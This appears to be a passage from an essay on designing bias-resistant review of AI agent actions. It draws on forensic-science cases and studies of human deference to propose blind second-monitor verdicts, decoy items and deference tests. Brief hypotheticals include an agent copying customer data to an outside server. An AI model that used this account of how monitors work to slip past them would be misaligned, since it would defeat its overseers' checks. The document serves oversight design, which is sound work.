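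The criteria can conflict. In *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024) asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's allegation of abuse, given a video of the police interview, its transcript and the suspect's statement. Nineteen would read the transcript, then watch the video, then read the statement, while 16 would start with the video and then read the transcript. Some thought the video was the most accurate record, but others feared that the child's visible emotion would sway them. Reviewers of an AI agent's session log face a similar choice. The raw commands are more objective than the agent's explanation, but harder to understand without it.

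Sequencing also has mixed experimental support. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, discuss their own experiment, in which 308 lay people estimated the risk that an offender would reoffend. Participants filled in a standard scoring tool, and some also read irrelevant facts about the case. These facts biased the final estimates equally whether participants read them before or after using the tool.

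Defenders of the method replied that it calls for excluding irrelevant facts, not showing them later. They also objected that participants learned the correct score after using the tool, which wouldn't happen in practice. Oberlader and Verschuere answered that psychologists often have no clear rules about which facts are relevant, and that the feedback gave everyone the same starting point. But the feedback also erased any benefit of a less biased first score, where sequencing should help most. The experiment shows that an unbiased first score doesn't protect the final judgement from bias if the irrelevant facts are shown before that judgement is made.

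*Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* found the same pattern when people judged whether a death from a single gunshot wound was suicide or murder. They changed their autopsy-based conclusions to fit the other information, whichever they saw first. That may have been sensible, since an autopsy often can't distinguish the two in such cases. If a later signal can legitimately change the conclusion, the organisation needs a separate record of what the judge thought before seeing it.

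### Recording a blind verdict first

A locked blind verdict provides that record, because the system saves the judge's answer, so that nobody can change it, before revealing the signal.

In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. To encourage others to think first, the researchers had them either decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

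| Measure | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Designs that made people think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Difficulty of the task (1–5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Complexity of the system (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The last column combines all three designs. The researchers found no significant differences between them, so the study can't show that deciding first works better than a short wait.

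The designs reduced deference to the AI but did not remove it. People who decided before seeing the AI's answer made their initial choice under the same conditions as people without AI, so about half of these choices were probably right in the cases where the AI was wrong. If their final accuracy in these cases was close to the combined figure of 27%, they abandoned nearly half of their correct choices. This is a strong reason to save the first verdict as well as the final one.

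Accuracy over all questions barely changed, so people must have gained less from the AI when it was right. A rough calculation from the table gives them 67% accuracy on those questions, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. The extra thought did not make the task feel harder, but people rated the system as more complex. Ratings are a poor guide for choosing a design, because people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

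Locking a verdict is easier with an AI monitor than with a person. The software can request the blind verdict in one call and reveal the signal in another, though this requires an extra call. It can also repeat the blind call later, because the model keeps no memory of the first one. The physics experiments showed that a monitor may still abandon a correct objection when it revises its verdict, so the log has to keep both versions.

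### Mixed queues and blind samples

A mixed queue includes unflagged items and some items whose correct answers the organisation already knows, so reviewers can infer less from an item's referral. The evidence line-up in forensic science is similar. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes it as a test in which examiners must find the right match among decoys.

After the Mayfield case, an internal FBI team proposed that up to 10% of the packages sent to blind verifiers contain decoys, which would be difficult pairs of prints that did not match. The laboratory tried to make realistic decoys but found the work too slow. It decided instead to have a second examiner blindly check cases that rested on a single print, including those where the first examiner had excluded the suspect or reached no conclusion, which meant real cases could serve as the decoys.

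Supervisors choose a blind verifier from another team and provide an unmarked photograph. Fingerprint examiners told the Office of the Inspector General that they couldn't guess the first conclusion. In an FBI study of examiners' accuracy, a second participant's independent judgement would have caught every false match and most of the wrongly rejected true matches. However, the laboratory's ordinary verifiers know the first examiner's conclusion and which finger to look at.

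Known items can also reveal when a reviewer has stopped paying attention, and they make bad items more common in the queue. But they have to look like real cases, and they only test for problems that someone has thought of. If they lead reviewers to expect bad items more often, the organisation has to allow for this when it interprets the reviewers' verdicts.

When blind review of every action would take too long, an organisation can review a random share blind. In the worked example, reviewers who see the filter's flag uphold 60% of flagged actions. If other reviewers judge 60 randomly chosen flagged actions without knowing about the flags and uphold 21%, the gap is far too large to be due to chance. At three minutes each, those 60 reviews take three hours. The sample must be random, because managers who choose "interesting" cases would get an unusually ambiguous set.

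### Requiring separate evidence

Another safeguard limits what people can do with a signal once they have seen it. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches. Facial recognition software had matched an image from a shop's security camera to an old driving licence photograph of him, and a security contractor who had only watched the recording had then picked him out of a photo line-up.

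Under the 2024 settlement of Williams's lawsuit, Detroit police may not arrest someone based only on a facial recognition match, or on a match followed by a photo line-up. They need independent evidence linking the person to the crime before they put that person in a line-up.

A line-up adds little after a match because the software has already searched for someone who looks like the culprit. The same problem affected Mayfield, whose print came from a database search designed to find the closest matches. One fingerprint examiner told the Office of the Inspector General that, in 14 years on a certification board, the examiner had seen 25 to 30 mistaken identifications. All but one involved candidates from computer searches.

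A second monitor that reads the same transcript as the filter is in a similar position to the witness at the line-up. Separate evidence might come from the server's logs, a test of the code, or asking the user whether they meant to delete the shared branches. The rule delays action and will sometimes prevent justified action. It also doesn't make the new evidence blind, since an investigator who already has a suspect may search only for evidence against that person.

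### A design for a staged pipeline

These procedures can work together in the pipeline from the worked example. There, the filter flags 585 of 10,000 actions, including 90 bad ones, and a blind second monitor calls 80% of bad actions and 10% of good ones unsafe. Suppose the filter also gives a short reason for each flag, and the system can hold flagged actions while the checks run.

The queue software combines the 585 flagged actions with 200 random unflagged ones, 50 known safe ones, and 50 known unsafe ones. It shuffles them and starts a new call to the second monitor for each. The monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, with the same prompt for every action. It doesn't see the filter's score or reason, or whether the action was flagged. The software saves the monitor's verdict, its probability that the action is bad, and the line that most influenced the verdict.

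The software then combines the filter's result with the blind verdict:

| Filter | Blind verdict | Chance the action is bad | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Unsafe | 59% | The action stays blocked and goes to a person |
| Flagged | Safe | 3.9% | The monitor sees the filter's reason and looks again |
| Not flagged | Unsafe | 0.8% | The case goes into a file for checking the filter |
| Not flagged | Safe | 0.02% | Nothing |

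An "unsafe" verdict from the monitor means very different things depending on the filter's result, so the two results should be combined outside the monitor. The percentages assume that the two checks make unrelated errors. In practice, the organisation should replace them with the shares it finds when people investigate a sample from each row.

About 464 flagged actions receive a blind verdict of "safe". In a new call, the monitor sees its blind verdict and the filter's reason, and checks that reason against the action. It may change its verdict only if it can quote evidence from the action. If it changes the verdict, the case goes to a person. Otherwise, the software releases the action. If the blind verdict was very confident, the person first judges the action without seeing either verdict.

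The log records the filter's version, score and reason, the blind verdict, the revised verdict with the quoted evidence, and the final outcome. It also records the time of each step and whether the action was flagged, chosen at random or already known. Anyone who later calculates a probability should use the blind verdict, because using the revised one would count the flag twice.

The monitor can defer to the filter only when it reviews an action a second time, and two small tests can detect this. In the first, the software makes an extra call for 50 of the 464 actions, asking the monitor to reconsider without showing it the filter's reason. People who know neither verdict then judge the actions on which the monitor changed its verdict. If the monitor reverses far more verdicts when it sees the reason, and most of those actions are harmless, it is deferring. An 80% chance of detecting a rise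 in reversals from 5% to 15% requires about 140 actions in each condition, or three batches of 10,000 at 50 per batch.

The second test uses the known actions. The monitor should clear about 45 of the 50 safe ones when blind. The software then gives it an invented reason to suspect each of those 45. If the monitor changes its verdict half the time, it will make about 22 induced errors in a single batch. If it makes none, its true rate of such errors is probably below 7%. The software can test false assurances in the same way on the unsafe actions that the monitor catches when blind, which should number about 40.

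| Calls to the second monitor per 10,000 actions | Number |
|---|---|
| Blind verdicts on flagged actions | 585 |
| Blind verdicts on random unflagged actions | 200 |
| Blind verdicts on known actions | 100 |
| Second looks with the filter's reason | 464 |
| Second looks without it | 50 |
| Second looks at known actions with a false reason | 85 |
| Total | 1,484 |

This is about 2.5 times the 585 calls the pipeline would otherwise make. If the filter returns only "block", the monitor has nothing to check in a second look. Dropping the second looks reduces the total to 885 calls, about 1.5 times the original number, and the table of combined verdicts can still use the flag.

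The 200 unflagged actions help disguise the flagged ones, but people can learn little from them about what the filter misses. Only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged actions are bad, so most samples of 200 will contain none. Even if people confirmed that all 200 were harmless, up to 1.5% of unflagged actions, or about 140 per batch, could still be bad. After 30 batches, the monitor would probably have caught about five of the filter's misses, but people would have to find them among about 600 false alarms.

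### When to show the signal

Withholding earlier flags from a reviewer is wrong when the delay would do more harm than the reviewer's deference to them. If an agent seems to be copying customer data to an outside server, the system should stop it based on the flag. A blind review can then help decide whether the agent may continue. If stopping the agent could also cause serious damage, the person in charge needs immediate access to all the monitors' findings.

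The first stage may also hold facts that no other stage can obtain. A network monitor might record where the data went, while the second monitor receives only the command that sent it. Dror advises against hiding information that is highly relevant and only slightly biasing, but would consider hiding information that is only slightly relevant and extremely biasing. The pipeline can often separate the relevant fact from the biasing judgment by passing on the destination address without the word "malicious". A probe produces only a score, which is better sent to the software that combines the verdicts than to the second monitor.

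Finally, a reviewer looking for one harmful command in a 5,000-line log could easily miss it without being told where to look. The software could highlight the suspicious passage along with four others chosen at random, and ask the reviewer to judge all five. This directs the reviewer's attention without revealing which passage the filter flagged, but it takes more reading than a single highlight and fails if the decoys are obviously harmless.
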